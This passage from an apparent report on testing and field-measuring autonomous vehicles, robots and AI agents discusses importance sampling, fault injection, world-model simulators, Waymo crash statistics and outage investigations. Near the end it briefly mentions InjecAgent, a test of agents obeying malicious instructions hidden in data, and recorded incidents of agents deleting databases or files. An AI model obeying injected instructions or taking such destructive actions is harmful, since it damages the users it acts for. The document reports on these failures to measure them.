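Suppose the robot also has a weakness that nobody suspects: it fails once in a million crossings because of unlit scooters, so its true failure rate is two in a million. The 10,000 runs without the cyclist have only about a 1% chance of including a scooter failure. If they include none, the makers would report one in a million, half the true rate. They would still calculate an error of only 10%, because they base it on the failures they saw. If the runs include one scooter failure, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to about 101 in a million. Averaging many repetitions of the method would give the right answer, but the makers run it only once.

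If the makers had put the cyclist in every run, they would have missed the scooter problem however long they tested. The estimate is correct on average only if every scenario that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) guards against extreme weights by always mixing in ordinary cases. The makers' half-and-half plan also does this, which keeps every weight at about 2 or less. With only 1% ordinary runs, a single scooter failure would have a weight of about 100 and would raise the estimate to about 5,000 in a million.

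Programs that automatically choose how to sample can make the same mistake, because they concentrate on the failures they have already found. In a mathematical test case with three groups of failures, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) showed that an existing method missed one group and produced a biased failure rate. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates another problem, where a method takes many of its samples from the unlikely cases between two groups of failures.

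### Training the traffic to be dangerous

The best-known use of importance sampling on driverless cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built simulated traffic from records of human driving, then trained a neural network to decide when one nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while all the other cars drove normally. They removed harmless moments from the training data because such a network learns nothing from them. On a two-lane highway, they discarded 99.78% of the time steps.

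| Tests of 400 m on a two-lane highway | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million tests | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,100. The crashes had unequal weights, so each added less information. By the table's figures, ordinary traffic needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision and the trained traffic about 290. For 25 km journeys the saving was smaller, from 1.7 million tests to 1,800.

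Feng and colleagues also show how a poor choice of sampling can mislead testers. In another version of their training method, the network caused more crashes as it learned, but the reweighted results underestimated the crash rate. A tester who judged the method by the number of crashes would have preferred this version.

They then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car detected. They reached the same precision in 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, where ordinary sampling would have needed more than 20 million on each. They proved that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that on average they match the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, but that traffic may not behave like real traffic. They varied the roads and the other vehicles but not the weather, so their tests would not have revealed the delivery robot's trouble with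 wet nights.

### Searching for failures

Testers who want to find faults to fix can search for failures directly, without an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search for the most likely path to a failure, since no developer can eliminate every failure in traffic. A learning program disturbs the simulation, for example by adding errors to the measured position of another car. It loses points if a run ends without a crash, and loses more the farther apart the vehicles stayed. It also loses points for improbable disturbances.

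Until recently, researchers had tried methods for finding failures in simulation almost entirely on simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck system. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 m, the typical error along the road is 2 m. They compared random noise with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model, a program that learned to generate increasingly dangerous noise.

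| Method | Runs after training | Runs with a simulated collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

The computation figures exclude the 1,000 training runs that each search method had first. Adaptive stress testing needed far less computation but tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, caused by noise that was much more likely to occur. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were failures of the planning software, which its developers could work on.

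None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. The 94.6% measures how well the search learned to cause collisions. Even the random runs are a poor guide to crash rates on the road, because Warner and colleagues set the noise to the maximum a sensor specification would allow instead of measuring a real sensor. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 runs without a collision are also consistent with a collision rate as high as one in 670 cut-ins.

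### Breaking the machine on purpose

In fault injection, testers cause a fault and watch how the system responds. The survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) gives the examples of exposing hardware to unusual temperatures or voltages, feeding software strange inputs, and distorting sensor data. Testers can also delay or drop messages between a machine and its operator, much as they inject tool errors into software agents.

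Most faults injected at random do no harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no safety hazard. The systems recalculate their commands many times a second and smooth the results, so a brief error usually disappears before it affects the car. A wrong command is also harmless on an empty road.

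They therefore looked for moments when a fault would matter, using a safety margin:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop.

In one example, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment the testers raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the autonomous car could no longer stop in time. To find such moments automatically, Jha and colleagues built a statistical model of how an error in one part of the system spreads to the others, and used it to predict which faults would make a positive margin negative.

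Simulating all 98,400 faults on the list would have taken 615 days. The model selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of those proved hazardous. The comparison with random injection is less fair than it looks, because the 5,000 random faults probably included many milder ones, such as a single wrong bit in the computer's memory. If they had come from the same list, at least 23 or so should have been hazardous.

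The computer also crashed or froze in 7.35% of the random injections, a problem that the safety margin does not measure. Jha and colleagues expected the backup systems in such vehicles to take over, but did not test this.

The main advantage of fault injection over a list of failures is that it can show whether the fallback works. An FMEA might list stopping at the kerb as the robot's response to a camera failure, but someone has to make the camera fail to check that the robot stops. The next table gives three invented examples.

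| What the makers do | What should happen | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same camera image over and over | The robot stops at the kerb and calls for help | Its alarm responds only to missing images, so it drives on |
| Delay the remote operator's video by three seconds | The robot rejects the operator's approval to cross | The robot checks when the approval arrived instead of when the camera took the images |
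| Stop the vision program halfway across the road | The robot uses its radar to reach the nearest kerb | The radar program is waiting for the vision program, so the robot stops in the lane |

Fault injection also saves a lot of testing. In the fault tree, the robot's camera failed on 0.5% of missions. The makers would have to run about 60,000 missions to see 300 camera failures, but they can inject 300 in a few days. If the robot reaches a safe stop every time, then by the 3/n rule, the fallback's failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The chance that both the camera and the fallback fail on a mission is then at most 0.5% × 1%, or one in 20,000.

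Calculating that figure requires the camera's failure rate, which fault injection does not measure. The figure is also reliable only if the injected failures resemble real ones. If water enters the robot's casing, the camera and radar may fail together, and unplugging only the camera would not reproduce this.

### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers have usually built simulators from 3D models and equations of motion. Since about 2025 they have also used world models, which are neural networks that learn from video to predict what a machine's cameras will show after each movement. Developers can change a scene by editing an image or typing a description, without modeling every object by hand.

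*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator for Waymo's driverless cars, built on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's own route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the cars' behaviour in these scenes matches their behaviour on real roads, and for the strangest scenes there may be no real recording to compare with.

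Robot researchers have published more comparisons of simulated and real results. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind checked a world model against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The model accurately ranked eight policies by success rate, and correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm performance more than a new background or extra objects on the table.

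The researchers also used the world model to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They then set up both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

But the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and each test lasted only eight seconds. Other world models overestimate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in its generated scenes than in reality, and robots in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) scored slightly higher in simulation than on real hardware. Testers therefore cannot apply the same correction to all world models.

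Rankings are more dependable, though their reliability still varies. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely matched a real-world ranking of eight policies, using only 100 hours of computing on a graphics processor. But one of the models in *Compression Forcing* (2026) ranked a partly trained policy above its better, fully trained version. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.99 between six world models and a conventional simulator, each based on only five policies.

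A simulator that evaluates one set of policies accurately may not do so for another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the model. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports on one world model whose errors grew with the policies' skill. That model followed the overall trend well but underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. *PrimeSim*'s own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

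An error of 2.8 percentage points is small for policies that succeed on 29% to 85% of tasks, but an estimate with that error would be useless for checking the delivery robot's safety target. The makers want fewer than one dangerous mistake in 10,000 crossings, or 0.01%, and 2.8 points is 280 times that. *PrimeSim* also measured its error against LIBERO, which is itself a simulator.

### How closely simulated rates match real ones

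Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is good enough for estimating risk. The testers choose a tolerance ε and a confidence level, then compare the failure rate in simulation with the rate on the road. The simulator passes if

P(|simulated rate − road rate| < ε) > required confidence.

In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

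| Simulation | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the rates are within 2 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator, 2,000 runs | 45 | 2.25% | 83% | Fails |
| First simulator, 4,000 runs | 102 | 2.55% | 91% | Fails |
| Improved simulator, 2,000 runs | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 95% | Passes |

More runs reduce the random error, but only a better simulator can reduce the bias. The testers then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator's rate. The road trials gave 3.4%, which is outside the interval, and the tolerance would allow a true road rate of more than 4.5%.

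The test is almost worthless for very rare failures. If the real rate is one in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no failures, so a simulator that never produced a failure would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that testers would also need evidence about the quality of the physical models and how engineers developed them. They add that similar rates can come from quite different failures. The simulator would still pass if the robot hit cyclists in simulation as often as it hit vans on the street.

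Comparisons suggest that simulating what the sensors detect is a bigger problem than simulating how the vehicle moves. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. They ran the same scenarios in four ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated images, with virtual obstacles added to the real car's camera and depth images, and entirely in reality. Some failures appeared in one set-up and not in another. Using the real car made its movements realistic, but simulated images still led it to behave differently than it did in the fully real tests. Adding virtual obstacles to real images came closest to reality.

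Tests on a model car in a laboratory are weak evidence about full-sized vehicles, but larger comparisons are scarce. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both the accuracy of the sensor images and the behaviour of the car. Even those did not establish which differences change the result of a test, so making a simulator look more realistic may not make it better at predicting failures.

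The review distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, from false confidence, which is when a simulator misses real failures. The delivery robot's makers can measure false alarms by trying to reproduce simulated failures on a closed track. If 24 out of 30 also happen there, about a fifth of the simulator's warnings are false, and the makers have 24 real faults to fix, however often they occur on the street.

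False confidence is more dangerous. It is also harder to measure, because the makers have to start from real failures. They could rebuild 20 street failures in the simulator, leaving out any they had used to tune it, and count how many recur. If only 12 do (these figures are invented too), the simulator misses about 40% of failures like these, and a clean simulated run deserves much less weight. The makers cannot do this check until they have robots on the street and good records of what went wrong.

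## Records from deployed systems

Records from real use avoid the main weakness of simulation, because the streets, weather and other drivers are real. But someone has to decide which events to record and what to compare them with, and the software keeps changing while the records build up. Driverless cars have the fullest public records, which cover crashes much better than time out of service.

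### Waymo's cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes the list of crashes, the mileage and the method, so other researchers can check the result.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
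|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must send to the federal road safety regulator. It counts a crash if anyone was reportedly injured, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police records of human crashes do not count vehicles in those situations.

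The rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo knows only its own cars' mileage, so it has to compare its rate with the per-driver figure. If it used the combined figure, a driver with an average record would appear to crash twice as often as average.

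The human benchmark comes from police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the injury figure to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The comparison for crashes that set off an airbag has no such adjustment, and it also gives an 82% reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

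Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. These counts are large enough that chance adds little uncertainty, and a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the counts are about 3 and 58, a reduction of 95% with an interval from about 85% to 99%. These intervals account only for chance in Waymo's crash count, not for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many injuries go unreported.

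San Francisco has a large influence on the total. It accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers, because its benchmark is so high. In the other four areas together, the reduction is about 73%. Waymo's own rates vary much less than the benchmarks do, so the percentage reduction in a new city would depend largely on how often human drivers crash there.

### A second count

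*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It counts only those crashes in the federal reports on driverless cars that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of raising the crash figures for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes.

The study began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of these did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. Of the remaining 736, the researchers judged that 159 were, or might be, serious enough to report, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval, 60% to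 75%).

For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two studies differ more on San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes but only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Their benchmark for injury crashes there is 1.27 per million miles, compared with Waymo's 6.71. The allowance for unreported injuries explains only part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues also used the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives most. Comparing the cars with suburban drivers is unfair if the cars drive mostly downtown, but Waymo's 90% for San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

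Both studies count crashes that other drivers caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by being too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place. Waymo wrote the reports behind this review, so they may favour its cars, but Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but this difference could be chance because there were only 13 such crashes.

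### Objections and replies

Koopman's objection that a software update can invalidate earlier miles applies to these records too. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a similar point from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that separating them by software version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare.

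The reduction in injury crashes was 82% when Waymo had driven about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave the same figure at 220 million. Each figure covers all the miles driven by then, so it changes slowly even if recent safety changes a lot. If the cars had become twice as dangerous over the latest 51 million miles, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives a better estimate of how the current software performs than the cumulative rate does. In Phoenix, the cumulative rate was 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.56 up to June 2026, which implies a rate of about 0.50 for the six months in between. That estimate is based on only about 12 crashes, so the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 0.9. Six months of data from one city are not enough to show whether the newer software is better or worse.

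Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. If those crashes had injured people as often as the others did, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, although airbags go off in empty cars too. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

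The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard it as a fair measure of how people drive, but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Crashes are more common late at night, but a similar lack of mileage data prevents Waymo from fully adjusting for the time of day.

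Crash rates also miss some dangerous behaviour. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo said these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so no crash rate would include them. Other cases are left out because a crash counts only if something touches the car. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane in October 2025. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, its crash rate would omit this crash even if the company included freeways. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it matters more for a car that usually responds to a problem by stopping.

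### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would still have had a 33% chance of having none over that distance.

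At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only one, we could conclude with 95% confidence that their rate is lower, but not if they had been in two. The federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The crash is little evidence of how the Waymo was driving, but it counts in a comparison that ignores fault, and with numbers this small, one such crash can change the conclusion.

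The three serious crashes, against an expected 58, are better evidence. They make a lower death rate likely, unless the serious crashes Waymo's cars still have are unusually deadly. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

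### Disengagements

Before companies had many driverless miles, the most widely reported figure was the number of disengagements per mile. A disengagement is a handover from the automated system to the human driver who supervises it during a test. Either the system detects a problem and asks the driver to take over, or the driver notices one and steps in. California made companies report these handovers and published the results. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, so researchers could see within a few years that the rate fell as companies drove more miles.

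Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast disengagements, but they reject the falling trend as proof of safety because disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong. Sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and they get through it by luck. The driver also has less reason to pay attention as the car improves.

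Invented figures for the delivery robot show how a falling disengagement rate can mislead. Suppose that at first the robot gets into danger 100 times in 10,000 crossings, and its attendant steps in 90 times. After several updates it gets into danger 60 times in 10,000 crossings, but the attendant has grown bored and steps in 30 times. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, while the dangers that nobody dealt with have risen from 10 to 30. Rewarding attendants for a low disengagement rate would make this worse.

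Even when the trend is falling, the newest version may also be worse than the one before, and a forecast based on older versions will miss this until failures start to arrive. Zhao and colleagues still think disengagements are useful as near misses, from which engineers can learn what to fix. They also suggest that forecasts could help justify an assessor's starting confidence if companies first removed false alarms from their logs and found a way to add the dangers that drivers missed.

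The measure can't be used when a car has no driver on board. The closest substitute is how often vehicles request remote help, which companies have refused to disclose.

### Measured downtime of robots

In 2003, Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida reported early field records for 13 mobile robots. The robots ran for an average of about eight hours between failures and were available less than half the time, so the average outage lasted longer than the average period of work.

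The European project STRANDS later tried to keep robots working for weeks at a time in places such as offices and a care home. Nick Hawes and colleagues reported in 2017 that four deployments had totalled 104 days of autonomous operation and 116 km of travel. They measured how long a robot lasted before it needed unplanned help from an expert. They also measured how much of its permitted working time it spent on tasks, because a robot can be in working order and still do little.

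*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives newer figures from a fleet of 96 robots that learned to pack phones. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. There were 30 faults, so the run lasted about 11 hours. Faults took up 1.3% of total robot time, or about 27 minutes per fault.

The mean time between failures depends on which hours are counted. The fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, and in that time its 96 robots together accumulated about 35 hours of operation. Only about 65 robots were carrying out a task at any moment, and counting only their time gives about 24 hours. With 30 faults, chance alone could put the 35-hour figure anywhere from about 25 to 52 hours.

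The fleet's availability also has more than one answer:

| Question | Share of robot time |
|---|---|
| How much time did the fleet not lose to faults? | 98.7% |
| How much time did the robots spend on tasks? | About 68% |

The rest of the idle time includes breaks and the time people needed to reset the work area after each attempt. An engineer judging the robots' hardware would leave this time out, but a factory owner who needs a certain number of phones packed per hour would have to include it.

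The 30 faults affected 22 robots. If faults had occurred at random, about 26 robots would have had at least one. A few robots may therefore have been more fault-prone than the rest, but the evidence is weak.

These figures also do not count a badly packed phone as a fault. The robots made 9,834 attempts, and in separate tests their success rate was 79.2% before this training and 98.3% after it. If the rate during the run was between those values, about 170 to 2,000 attempts failed, far more than the number of breakdowns. People were also on hand throughout, and the control software restarted failed programs automatically. A delivery robot that broke down in the street would wait much longer than 27 minutes for help.

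### Outages of AI services

A software agent stops when the service that runs its language model stops. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, a 2025 study of incidents at Microsoft, found that the main cause was the underlying infrastructure rather than the models. The time needed to bring an incident under control also differed markedly from that for other cloud services, so repair times from ordinary software may not apply.

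*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four groups: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. People who separately sorted the incidents agreed closely, with a score of about 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A provider can use these groups to decide what to fix first. Calculating availability from the 156 incidents also requires the length of each one, the share of requests it affected and the period they cover. Even then, the average may not apply to a particular customer. Suppose an incident blocks a tenth of all requests for ten hours (invented figures). Averaged over all requests, this equals one hour of lost service, but if the shop's refund agent sends every request through the part that failed, the shop loses service for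 the full ten hours.

### Collections of agent incidents

Nobody outside the companies has a complete log of what software agents do, so researchers collect public reports of failures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records in two databases of AI incidents, which draw mainly on news reports. They searched for the names of agent products, for the databases' own "agentic" label, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept the 695 that involved a real agent, actual harm, and a breakdown between the agent and the people dealing with it.

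The researchers checked a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the two databases would contain about 230 more. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of 12 kinds of failure seems fairly complete for incidents that reach these databases.

Many incidents are never recorded in a database. One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only 6 were in both. The formula for estimating how many failures two FMEA teams have missed gives a total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents. The databases had recorded 30 of these between them. The true number is probably higher, because both databases tend to include the most publicized incidents and are likely to miss others, such as a wrong refund that the shop quietly corrected.

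*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) used different rules and collected 487 records. In 336 of them, an agent built on a generative model had acted, and 81 of those cases (24%) caused actual harm. That percentage can't be applied to agent failures in general, because a harmless mistake usually gets into such a collection only if someone finds it interesting enough to publish, while a harmful one, such as deleting a database, is more likely to be reported.

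These collections show what kinds of failure happen, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate requires a complete count of failures and the number of tasks agents attempted, and the collections have neither. If reported incidents doubled in a year while the use of agents tripled, agents would be failing less often per task, unless people had also become less likely to report problems.

The kinds of failure in the registry are still useful for checking what tests cover. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker, and they cover only three of the twelve parts of an agent system in which the registry records failures. The registry also contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still cause harm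 without being attacked, for example by deleting the wrong files.

### Who records downtime

A crash usually leaves evidence with other people, such as the other driver, the police or an insurer. But often only the operator knows how long a robot was out of service, and operators have little reason to publish bad figures.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal regulator, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its former competitor Cruise had 50 crashes that IIHS judged likely to merit a police report, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

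The crash reports are difficult to use. Companies black out parts of their descriptions, and sometimes the whole description. Until June 2025 companies also had to report very minor contacts, and Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes they examined too slight for a person to report. The regulator then raised the damage threshold for reporting, so fewer reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

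A rule about crashes doesn't cover a car that blocks a lane for an hour without causing one, so outsiders may have to estimate downtime from the news. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 and started to bring them back in late July. The service was unavailable for two or three months of its first year, so its availability was about 80%, before counting the gradual return or any smaller interruptions.

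Little published research draws on deployed systems. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) reviewed studies of reliability and scalability in cloud computing and related AI systems. Of the 1,003 studies whose abstracts made the testing method clear, 66% used prototypes or test set-ups, 18% used simulations, and 16% used data from real services or deployed their ideas in one. Studies of robots and of computing outside data centres relied mainly on simulations and test set-ups. These shares are approximate, because a language model did much of the sorting and the main search found only 21 of 62 suitable studies from an earlier search.

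Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage figures for each month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. The equivalent for downtime would be the hours each vehicle should have been working and the hours it was unable to work.

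## Investigations of single failures and outages

Companies seldom publish how long their vehicles stand idle, but some of the figures become public after a large failure. Regulators demand answers, cities check those answers against their own logs, and the manufacturer may have to file a recall notice. These documents explain a single failure in far more detail than a crash rate can, and they sometimes show whether anyone had analysed the possibility of that failure beforehand.

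### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. A car that is unsure asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. By Waymo's count, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But by about 5 p.m. the cars were sending requests much faster than usual, and some were stuck waiting at junctions.

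Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, reports that 829 of the company's cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the cars averaged about two stops each. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, and perhaps far longer, but Waymo treats their lengths as confidential. Waymo also says that some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

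The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline; Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
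| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a Waymo blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

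The accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours, but the firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One took 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many more because its staff were too busy to write them down.

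Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It has since begun adapting them to the size of its fleet. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert.

Waymo had therefore analysed what one car should do at a dark signal, but it is less clear whether it had analysed what would happen if hundreds of cars asked for help at once. A month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and its safety case, the structured argument that its service is safe enough. Passing the audit did not prevent the backlog. Philip Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the event an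 "operational management failure", placing the fault more in how the company ran the fleet than in the driving software.

An emergency in June 2025 had also given warning of problems with the hotline. Dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. A state law now requires companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes another new rule, which lets emergency officials declare zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid.

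### The Wuhan halt

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the cars' emergency buttons also did not work and the customer hotlines were busy, so some passengers called the police. The doors opened, but GDN Online reports that some people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars, though police said nobody was hurt. Officers and company staff went from car to car, letting people out and towing the cars away. They freed the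 last passengers in the early hours of the next morning, at least three hours after the first reports.

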